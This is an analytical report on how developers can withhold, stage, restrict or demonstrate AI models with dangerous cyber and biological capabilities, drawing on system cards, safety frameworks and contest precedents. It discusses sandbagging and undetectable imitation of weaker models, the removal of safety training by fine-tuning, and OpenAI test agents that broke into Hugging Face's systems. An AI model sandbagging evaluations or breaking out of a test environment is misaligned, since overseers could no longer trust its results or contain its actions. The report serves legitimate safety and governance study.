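# Alternatives to public release for AI models with dangerous capabilities: demonstrations, staged release and restricted access

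## The options between secrecy and public release

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and its behaviour in safety tests, for a new language model called Claude Mythos Preview. The card was 244 pages long, as Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) noted, but Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, a skill that could have helped attackers as well as defenders if it had been widely available.

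A dangerous capability is one that would let a model or its user cause severe harm, such as by breaking into networks or helping to make a biological weapon. A developer that finds one in its model can release the model anyway or tell nobody about it. The non-deployment options fall between those extremes, and all stop short of general public availability. The developer can keep the model for its own work (internal-only use), show the capability to observers (a demonstration), publish what the model produced, let outsiders test it, widen availability in steps (staged release), or admit only vetted users (restricted access). Anthropic combined several of these options for Mythos Preview. Its staff used an early version from 24 February, government organisations and other outside groups tested the model, and a small number of partners that maintain important software received it for defensive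 work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

The options differ in how well outsiders can check the developer's claims and in how accessible that checking makes the capability to people who would misuse it. Both depend on what the developer hands over.

### Weights, interfaces and safeguards

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model, but the computers needed for large models are expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even in a compressed form, at a cost of about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting computers lowers this barrier, and so does using small models that developers train to imitate large ones. Some of these small models run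 on a personal computer.

Most commercial models are offered through structured access, which means that people use the model through an interface and never receive a copy. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an application or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests automatically. Because every request passes through machines that the developer controls, the developer can log requests, limit how many a customer sends, close accounts or quickly replace the model.

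Safeguards come in two main forms. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines requests such as those for malware. Classifiers are separate filters, often models themselves, that screen requests and answers and block the ones they flag. Because so much of the protection sits outside the weights, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, treat safety measures as an attribute of the whole system rather than the model. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and only vetted organisations get Mythos. Developers may also keep a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which Anthropic used for part of its risk testing of Mythos Preview. Interpreting a claim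 about what a model can do therefore requires knowing which version produced the result.

Neither form of safeguard is fully reliable, even on the developer's own servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, concludes that attackers still get past them at a high rate. Both are far less effective when users can download the model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable an external filter. Users can also undo refusal training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

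Downloads are also permanent. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after external evaluation showed that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for users who had downloaded gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model (one whose weights anybody can download) with more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can take down a model's page, which stops casual users, but determined users can still get the model if a copy survives elsewhere. Copies also cross borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a shared international concern.

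### Solaiman's gradient of release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023), of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, arranges the options on a scale of six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. She writes that as developers move toward the open end of the scale, they give up control and outsiders gain the ability to audit.

When a model is fully closed, only its developer can study it, and outsiders may not know it exists. If outsiders see any of its output, the developer has selected it. Solaiman mentions demonstrations that showed only animals or human silhouettes, so nobody could use them to judge the system's wider abilities or its biases.

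Her level of gradual or staged release is a movement along the scale rather than a fixed point on it. The developer widens availability over weeks or months and uses the intervals to watch for abuse and study possible harms, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Staged release depends on good security in the meantime. Stability AI began in 2022 with a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

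Hosted access lets people only submit requests and read the answers. An API supports systematic research, because a program can send a long series of test questions. Outsiders sometimes learn things that the developer never announced. For example, they used a testing tool from the research group EleutherAI to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through its API. The developer can still log requests, limit their rate and revoke access. Some APIs also permit fine-tuning, which reduces the developer's control a little. Zhan and colleagues, cited by Toh and Jain, removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service, though a provider can detect such attacks and revoke the attacker's access.

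When a model's weights are downloadable, researchers can examine its internals and test modified versions, but the developer can no longer see what anyone does with it. Fully open systems, such as EleutherAI's GPT-J, also include the training data and code, so outsiders can study how training shaped the model. For a model too weak to be dangerous, these substantial benefits may well outweigh the loss of control.

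In Solaiman's scheme, a developer chooses who gets access separately from how the model is offered, and can restrict access to a hosted model, an API or a download. Restrictions are least reliable for downloads, because one recipient can send the file to anybody, but users of a hosted model can also share passwords and screens.

The scale is too coarse at its closed end for dangerous capabilities. Demonstrations and published results both leave the model fully closed, but an observer who chooses the task learns much more than someone who reads an announcement. Outside evaluation gives a few people gated access for a limited time, sometimes with fewer safeguards than a customer would meet. Restricted access is gated use of an interface for as long as the developer allows. The scale also does not show how easily people can use what they get. Solaiman and colleagues separate release, meaning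 what is available, from access, which also depends on cost, ease of use and usefulness. For example, an unskilled attacker who could do nothing with a file of weights can use a closed model through a simple chat window.

| Option | Who touches the model | What outsiders can verify | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-only use | The developer's staff | Nothing | The weights, through theft or an insider |
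| Demonstration | The developer's staff, while observers watch or set tasks | That the model did this task under these conditions | The output or method on display |
| Published results | The developer's staff | Whatever readers can check without the model, such as a mathematical proof or a real software flaw | Details of the finding |
| Outside evaluation | Selected testers, for a limited time | Performance on tests of their own choosing | Test records, prompting methods, login details |
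| Staged release | A group that grows at each step | More at each step, including effects in real use | Whatever the current step exposes |
| Restricted access | Vetted users, through an interface | Usefulness in their own work | Harmful outputs, shared accounts |
| General access through an interface | Anyone with an account | Behaviour with safeguards on | Outputs that slip past the safeguards |
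| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nearly everything, including internals and modified versions | The model itself, permanently |

### When the proof is what a misuser wants

A developer that wants to convince others that a model has a dangerous capability has to show them evidence, and the most convincing evidence is often the most useful to steal. For example, a sceptic can dismiss a bare announcement that a model can break into a web browser. A working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw in the browser to make it do what an attacker wants, is much harder to dismiss, but it can also be used in an attack. Letting the sceptic use the model freely on targets of their own choosing would settle the question, but it would also hand over the capability itself. In biology, the equivalent of the exploit is a laboratory protocol, which an expert could use to judge whether the model's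 advice would work, but which someone else could follow.

Publishing only part of the evidence for a dangerous capability is of limited help. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, distinguishes factual information, such as the number of nuclear warheads a country has, from information about how to do something. The owner of facts can share some and withhold others. Know-how has both good and bad applications, and Shevlane sees no "sweet spot" at which the recipient knows enough for only the good ones. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive, without the last piece of code that produces text. Users who found a substitute for the missing code online had the full chatbot, and the rest could not generate any text. Shevlane instead proposes structured access, which lets people use a model without getting a copy of it.

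A capability claim involves both sides of that distinction. The developer can share the fact that its model can break into browsers as safely as a count of warheads, but the exploit that proves it is know-how. Much of the skill in demonstrations and outside tests therefore lies in finding evidence that establishes the fact without revealing the know-how. This is easier for software than for biology. An exploit is worth little to an attacker once the software maker has fixed the flaw and its customers have installed the repair, but people can't be protected against a pathogen in the same way.

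Showing too little also has a drawback, because people may doubt the developer's reason for withholding a model. Ars Technica, in its item on the Mythos Preview card, left open whether Anthropic's reason was true.

The same conflict affects the description of methods. Testers use prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning to bring out what a model can do, a process called elicitation, and results vary greatly with it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI hacking tools, accordingly asks providers to disclose the elicitation conditions along with the score. But the details others need to reproduce a result are equally useful to an attacker, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global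 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

### Proving that a model can, and that it cannot

One success under conditions that an observer can vouch for proves that a model can do something, such as break into a browser, even if it fails on later attempts. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a completed task is little evidence of when the model would attempt it again, how reliably it would succeed or whether its deployment would permit the harm.

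No number of failures proves that a model cannot do something. A model with a 3 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would still fail a hundred times in a row about one time in twenty, so testers who see a hundred straight failures can barely rule out a success rate that high. An attacker who made a thousand attempts at that rate would expect about thirty successes. Even this may understate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker prompts the model in the same way the testers did.

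Attackers may draw out abilities that a model's evaluators missed. *Frontier Lag* relays an observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models which fail without tools or scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, retry and run programs) often succeed with better elicitation. A model may also deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Van der Weij and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a model approximately imitate the ability profile of a weaker one.

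Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives a limit on testing that remains however hard the testers press the model. He describes any agent, whether model or examiner, by the inputs it can tell apart. Two inputs *s* and *s′* belong to the same class for agent *A* when *A* perceives them identically, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*s*) = *P*<sub>A</sub>(*s′*), and *A* must then respond to both in the same way. For example, if an examiner cannot tell red from green, a candidate with full colour vision who knows this can answer as though the colours were the same without the examiner noticing. If the roles are reversed, the colour-blind candidate gives the same answer to a red card and a green one and fails. The examiner can expose a shortfall below their own level by trying the right pair of inputs, but ability above that level can stay hidden. Passing therefore gives only a lower bound on what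 the model can distinguish.

The theorem covers the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task, and it assumes that the model has accurate information about how its examiner perceives inputs. It implies that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the model did not conceal it, though the theorem does not show that any existing model conceals anything. A more perceptive examiner can help detect imperfect concealment, but Mahran concludes that no behavioural test can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model.

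A developer can justify holding a model back by showing that it can do harm, which may take only a single exploit. General release is harder to justify because the developer must claim that the model cannot do harm, or that the safeguards will hold, and its only evidence is a record of failed attempts to elicit harm and an account of how hard people tried. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls this difference in evidence the best case for restricting access, since a provider that cannot set a limit on what others will elicit has reason to be cautious. Taken alone, that argument would justify restricting every model, including harmless ones, because the same uncertainty applies to all of them. It is stronger when someone has already observed the model doing something dangerous, or when the release would be irreversible. For open weights, the paper asks providers to run their elicitation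 testing before release, because they will have no control afterwards.

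## Deciding whether to hold a model back

A developer that has seen its model do something dangerous has a reason to hold it back, though not necessarily a sufficient one. The harm that a release would add depends on what attackers can already do without the model, and a delay helps only until they can get an equivalent elsewhere. Delay also keeps the model from people who would use it well. Companies' written policies deal mostly with dangerous capabilities, so developers normally consider those first.

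### Capability thresholds

The leading AI companies set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which a model needs extra protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

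| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Develops working exploits for previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
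| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI can release a model that crosses the High threshold, but in biology and cybersecurity it must first have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it needs such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the company's leaders then decide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects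 that nobody can tell how much assurance about the misuse safeguards would be sufficient.

Anthropic used to have a similar rule. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the matching safeguards in place and assessing the model again. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The version in force since 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around a plan called the Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, and it provides for external review of the reports.

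Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are not equivalent to OpenAI's Critical threshold. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they mark the point at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before launching a model that has reached one externally, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

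### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The benchmark scores alone were weak evidence. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its training data may have included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much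 better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. It also found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

The expert-led tests came closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's security staff gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could break out of a widely used browser's protections and run its own code. Staff then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also developed an attack, in less than 12 hours, that gave an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

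Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's own experts described success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore relied on judgement to designate Astra as Critical, which the framework allows. The decision was sensible because Irregular's failed attempts do not disprove OpenAI's successful ones, and waiting for Astra to break into many more systems would have left a very capable attacker under weaker controls.

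Small scoring choices can also decide whether a model crosses a threshold. On one test of hands-on biological knowledge, OpenAI's warning line was 80 per cent. Astra refused many of the questions and scored 63 per cent, but its score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI used the higher figure because a model may refuse questions it could answer. Astra passed the line on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

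OpenAI did not follow its Critical rule exactly. The framework required the company to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Instead, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued smaller ones under stricter controls. The pause was partly a response to a July incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework. Two weeks later OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, and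 on 3 September it launched the model with the most advanced cyber functions limited to a small group.

OpenAI thus worked out what would count as safe enough while a finished model was waiting for release. It published some of its evidence. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the remaining requests, about one in twelve, OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring. But the framework contains no number that an outsider could judge those results against.

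### Marginal risk

A threshold shows that a model could contribute to severe harm, but not how much harm its release would add. That addition is the marginal risk, and for a rough estimate a developer can divide potential attackers into groups and add up

Δ*H* = Σ *n*<sub>i</sub> × (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *q*<sub>i</sub>) × *d*<sub>i</sub>

where *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of attempts that group *i* makes, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the new model, *q*<sub>i</sub> is the chance without it, and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the damage from a success. This simple version leaves out people who would try only because the model exists. For them, *q*<sub>i</sub> is zero.

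Capability tests mainly help to estimate *p*, while *q* depends on the best alternative each group can get, which may be a rival's hosted model, open weights, specialised software or a human expert. To assess a rival's hosted model, the developer needs results from the same tests with the same budget, and an estimate of how often attackers get past the rival's safeguards. Irregular made this kind of comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had the higher success rate, and Irregular estimated that each success with it cost about a third as much, which matters for attackers who can afford many attempts.

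To compare a new model fairly with an open-weight one, testers have to prepare the open-weight model as an attacker would, by removing its refusals, fine-tuning it for the task and giving it good tools. If they test it as downloaded, they will underestimate *q* and make the new model look more dangerous than it is.

A misuser's best alternative to a new model may be specialised software rather than another chatbot. OpenAI asked Astra to design DNA sequences that bind to particular proteins and compared the results with those of Ledidi, a free design program. Astra's designs beat Ledidi's only 11 per cent of the time, so a misuser would do better with the free program for that task. In another test, models predicted which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, compared with 0.288 for a simple method using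 an open-weights protein model and 0.529 for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On this measure, Astra improves on the free method but not on its predecessor.

The developer needs to know what human experts can do, how long they take and how easily an attacker could recruit one. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, 36 experts averaged 22 per cent and Astra scored 56 per cent. The gap probably overstates the model's advantage, because answering questions is only part of laboratory work. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion about biology.

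No capability test measures *n*, the number of people who would try to misuse the model. Reports of misuse on existing services give some indication, but they miss people who use open weights on their own machines.

Whether to hold a model back can depend on the baseline used to judge its danger. OpenAI defines its High threshold in biology by comparison with the tools of 2021, so a model can cross it and still add little to what rival models offer today. Comparing with today's models gives a better estimate of what one release will change. But if developers always use that comparison and each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable, even though the total increase over several years can be large. A fixed baseline prevents this by measuring every model against the same starting point.

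OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition slows a race to the bottom but does not stop one, since two companies could take turns lowering their safeguards toward the level of a third.

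### How long a delay helps

Once an equivalent model is available as open weights, withholding the original does little to prevent misuse. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weights models trailed the best closed models by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that two leading Chinese models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

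The value of such a lead depends on how fast models improve. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI rates cyber tasks by how long human experts take to do them. It estimated in February 2026 that the length of task the best models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If open-weights models follow the same curve four to seven months behind, they can handle tasks 36 to 55 per cent as long as the best closed models can. When the best closed model can do tasks that take an expert ten hours, open ones can do tasks that take about four to five and a half.

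That calculation is rough. AISI's test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI could not measure its limit. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress. AISI also tested the models on small, undefended networks, where a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. Defended networks would be harder for both closed and open models.

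A developer cannot assume that the lag equals the length of a useful delay. If the lag runs from the day the closed model first existed, part of it passes while the developer is deciding. After two months of internal use, for example, a four-month lag has only two months left. If the lag runs from one public release to another, it does not directly apply to a model the developer has never released. Theft of the weights would end the lead immediately.

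Withholding a model may also lengthen the lag before competitors match it. Competitors can train their own models on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation, but only if they have access to it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts to distill its models. Estimates of the lag based on closed models that were on sale may therefore be too low for a model that is withheld.

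### What withholding costs

If a model is held back, defenders lose its most obvious benefit, the chance to find flaws before attackers do. That benefit can be large. In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had built for security work, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and 588 of those flaws were new.

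However, OpenAI's own staff made those discoveries, so they did not depend on release. A developer can search important public software itself and report what it finds. It cannot search the private systems of banks, hospitals and manufacturers, or know which neglected program a particular company relies on. If the developer holds the model back, defenders mainly miss the flaws that those organisations would have found with it. Vetted users who are given access can still find some of those flaws.

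When a developer holds a model back, scientists lose a research tool, sometimes because of the same ability that causes concern. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, asked the model to rebuild biological AI models from their published descriptions. A version of Astra without safeguards reached 83 per cent of the published performance on average, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a tool would save biologists a lot of work but could also help someone with bad intentions.

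A developer that withholds a model loses sales while competitors keep selling, and it may fall behind in research. OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Astra would need much of the same monitoring after release, so not all of this cost comes from withholding it. The competitive loss is harder for one company to avoid. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI complains that it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

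OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits as a remedy. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass the next limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. Until outsiders can verify such values, a company that stops at a shared limit has to trust that its rivals have stopped there too.

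### Sudden jumps or a head start for defenders

A long delay can itself be dangerous if the company keeps improving its models in the meantime. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post written about four months after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, describes how staff use each new model to help build a more capable one while the public has only an older model. Officials and outside researchers cannot prepare for abilities they have never seen, and the few people with access gain power over everyone else. When the company releases its newest model, everyone faces all the improvements at once.

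At AISI's doubling time, a company that kept training but released nothing for a year would then release a model that could complete cyber tasks about six times as long as its last public model could. If it released a model every four months, each could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the one before.

The post also sets out the opposing case. A company could delay each model just long enough that its public releases never add to the capabilities already generally available, and let defenders use the better model in the meantime. Defenders would then always be ahead of attackers, who would have only the public models. The post accepts that this might be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term, but warns that it would be expensive and would need great discipline, since one lapse would produce the sudden jump that the strategy is meant to avoid.

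The case against delay depends on three assumptions: that development continues at full speed, that defenders learn more than attackers from wide use, and that access for selected outsiders is a poor substitute for release. The post offers the third as a guess. It is doubtful for cybersecurity, where a few maintainers of popular software can protect millions of users. It is more plausible for public understanding, because a politician or a school cannot learn much from a model that only security engineers may use.

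The case for a gap depends on defenders being able to use their lead to protect systems and people before it runs out. Software makers have to write the repairs and customers have to install them within the few months before open-weight models catch up. In biology, a head start is less useful because there is often nothing to repair. But refusals also do less harm there, according to the post, because a model can decline dangerous biological requests without hindering most defenders. That favours releasing the model with strict refusals over withholding it entirely, provided the refusals hold.

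The post concludes that delaying release reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over the next one to five years and is probably harmful after that. It recommends delaying release only if development and internal use slow down as well. OpenAI partly did this with Astra, since it held back training runs as well as the release, and only 27 days passed between its first warning and the launch. It has since moved more of its checks to earlier stages. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before it reached outside users. If the company applies those reviews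 strictly, its staff can't use a model that fails the first one in their everyday work either, so the gap between the models available to staff and those available to the public grows more slowly.

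## Demonstrating a capability before observers

A developer that withholds a model may still need other people to believe what the model can do. Software makers have to decide whether to rush out patches, and officials have to decide whether to act, but most of them will never use the model themselves. A demonstration is one way to convince them.

No frontier developer appears to have demonstrated a dangerous capability under independent supervision with all the rules announced beforehand. Government experts tested Mythos Preview, for example, but in private. The nearest precedents are competitions, scientific trials and private briefings, and each handled some of the problems well.

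### A procedure

Suppose that a developer wants to show that its model can take over a company's computer network. It could proceed as follows.

1. The developer writes down a claim precise enough to fail. "The model can hack networks" is too vague. A better claim is that the model, starting from one employee's account, will gain full control of a simulated network in at least three of ten attempts. The developer also specifies the version of the model and its safeguards.
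2. It chooses a harmless task that needs the same skills, in this case an attack on a simulated network with planted flaws. Outside experts should judge how closely the task resembles a real attack, since a stand-in that is too easy exaggerates the danger and one that is too hard hides it.
3. It invites observers who can follow the work and whom the intended audience will believe. A separate task-setter, with nothing to gain from either result, builds the network and keeps the details from the developer until the day, so that nobody can rehearse.
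4. It announces the date, the number of attempts, the human help allowed and the computing budget. If the rules themselves would reveal too much, it can give them to the observers in confidence or publish a hash commitment, a short fingerprint that later proves nobody altered the document.
5. Staff run the model on isolated machines, and an outsider checks the isolation. This protects real systems and prevents hidden help. The developer's own assurance is not enough, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.
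6. The observers log every attempt, and the developer reports all of them, including crashes and attempts that staff stopped early.
7. Everyone agrees before the start what the observers may take away. A score and a signed statement reveal little, but a full record of the attack could teach others to repeat it. Experts can study that record in the room and leave it there.

### Hidden attempts

The number of attempts matters because a developer can otherwise show only the ones that worked. Suppose that a model succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. If the developer tries 50 times in private, the chance of at least one success is

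1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92

A developer whose model succeeds only rarely can still show people a genuine recording of a success. A viewer who takes it for a typical attempt will greatly overestimate the model's ability.

Now suppose that the developer announces ten attempts and says that at least three will succeed. To find the chance that the same model passes, subtract the chances of zero, one and two successes from 1:

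1 − (0.95<sup>10</sup> + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>9</sup> + 45 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95<sup>8</sup>) ≈ 0.01

A model that succeeds on half its attempts would pass the announced test about 95 per cent of the time. The test therefore distinguishes between two models that would look identical in a recording of one success.

The date matters for the same reason. A developer that secretly repeated a ten-attempt session would need about 60 sessions for an even chance of getting one with three successes. Running that many would be a lot of work for people, but an automated test could do it overnight.

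Observers also need to know the computing budget, because with enough computing the model could make ten tries within each announced attempt and submit only the best. If it can recognise a success, which is easy for an exploit because it either works or does not, its success rate per attempt rises from 5 to 40 per cent. It would then pass the three-in-ten test about 83 per cent of the time. Repeated tries are a realistic way to attack a network, so the developer need not forbid them, but it should tell observers that they are watching a hundred tries rather than ten.

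A single supervised success is still worth showing, since an attacker may be content with one success in 50 attempts. But the success rate affects the attacker's costs and how many attackers could afford to try.

### Grading at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The problems are harmless, but like a developer with a dangerous model, the companies wanted people to believe in an ability that outsiders could not test.

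OpenAI arranged its own grading of its model's answers to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model followed the same rules as the contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. The contest's own markers, known as coordinators, graded Google's answers, and Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Google also waited longer to publish. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the Olympiad's board had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim.

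Official grading could confirm that Google's answers were right, but not how the model had produced them. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed Google's result. But he warned that the Olympiad could not validate the methods, including the amount of computing and any human involvement, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. The article adds that AI models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which is the loophole described above.

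Both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician could check them, and the official grade added less information than it seemed to. The main open questions were about the conditions under which the models produced the proofs, which the markers had not supervised for either company.

Some people involved in the marking also doubted that the grading was official. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of the graders, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of markers is very different from going through the contest's full process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives taking laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to grade answers on the spot. Coordinators normally use a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders and consult each other to keep the marks consistent.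 The coordinator does not name the companies, and Dolinar's confirmation is good evidence for Google's score. But according to the same account, the contest had no formal rules for AI entrants. A company could have kept quiet if its model had failed, whereas the Olympiad publishes a student's mark even if it is zero.

*IMO 2025* recommends controlled tests in which an arbiter from outside the AI companies sets and publishes the conditions. The arbiter would also need to choose problems of suitable difficulty. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* set out what different results would mean. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. A gold medal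 was therefore weak evidence of progress. An arbiter can make a result more informative by including several tasks of intermediate difficulty.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, came closer to the full procedure. Teams built automated systems to find flaws in open-source software, prove the flaws existed and repair them. DARPA had planted the flaws, so it knew what the systems should find.

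The rules of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge dealt with most of the doubts that the Olympiad left open. DARPA (2024) scored the semifinal with a public algorithm, and the organisers verified the results. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second in the final, says that the rules prohibited human interaction. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 42 teams competed in the semifinal and seven reached the final. Each finalist had four hours of cloud computing to work on 54 million lines of code. A month before the final results, DARPA (2025) published the prizes and the date when it would name the winners.

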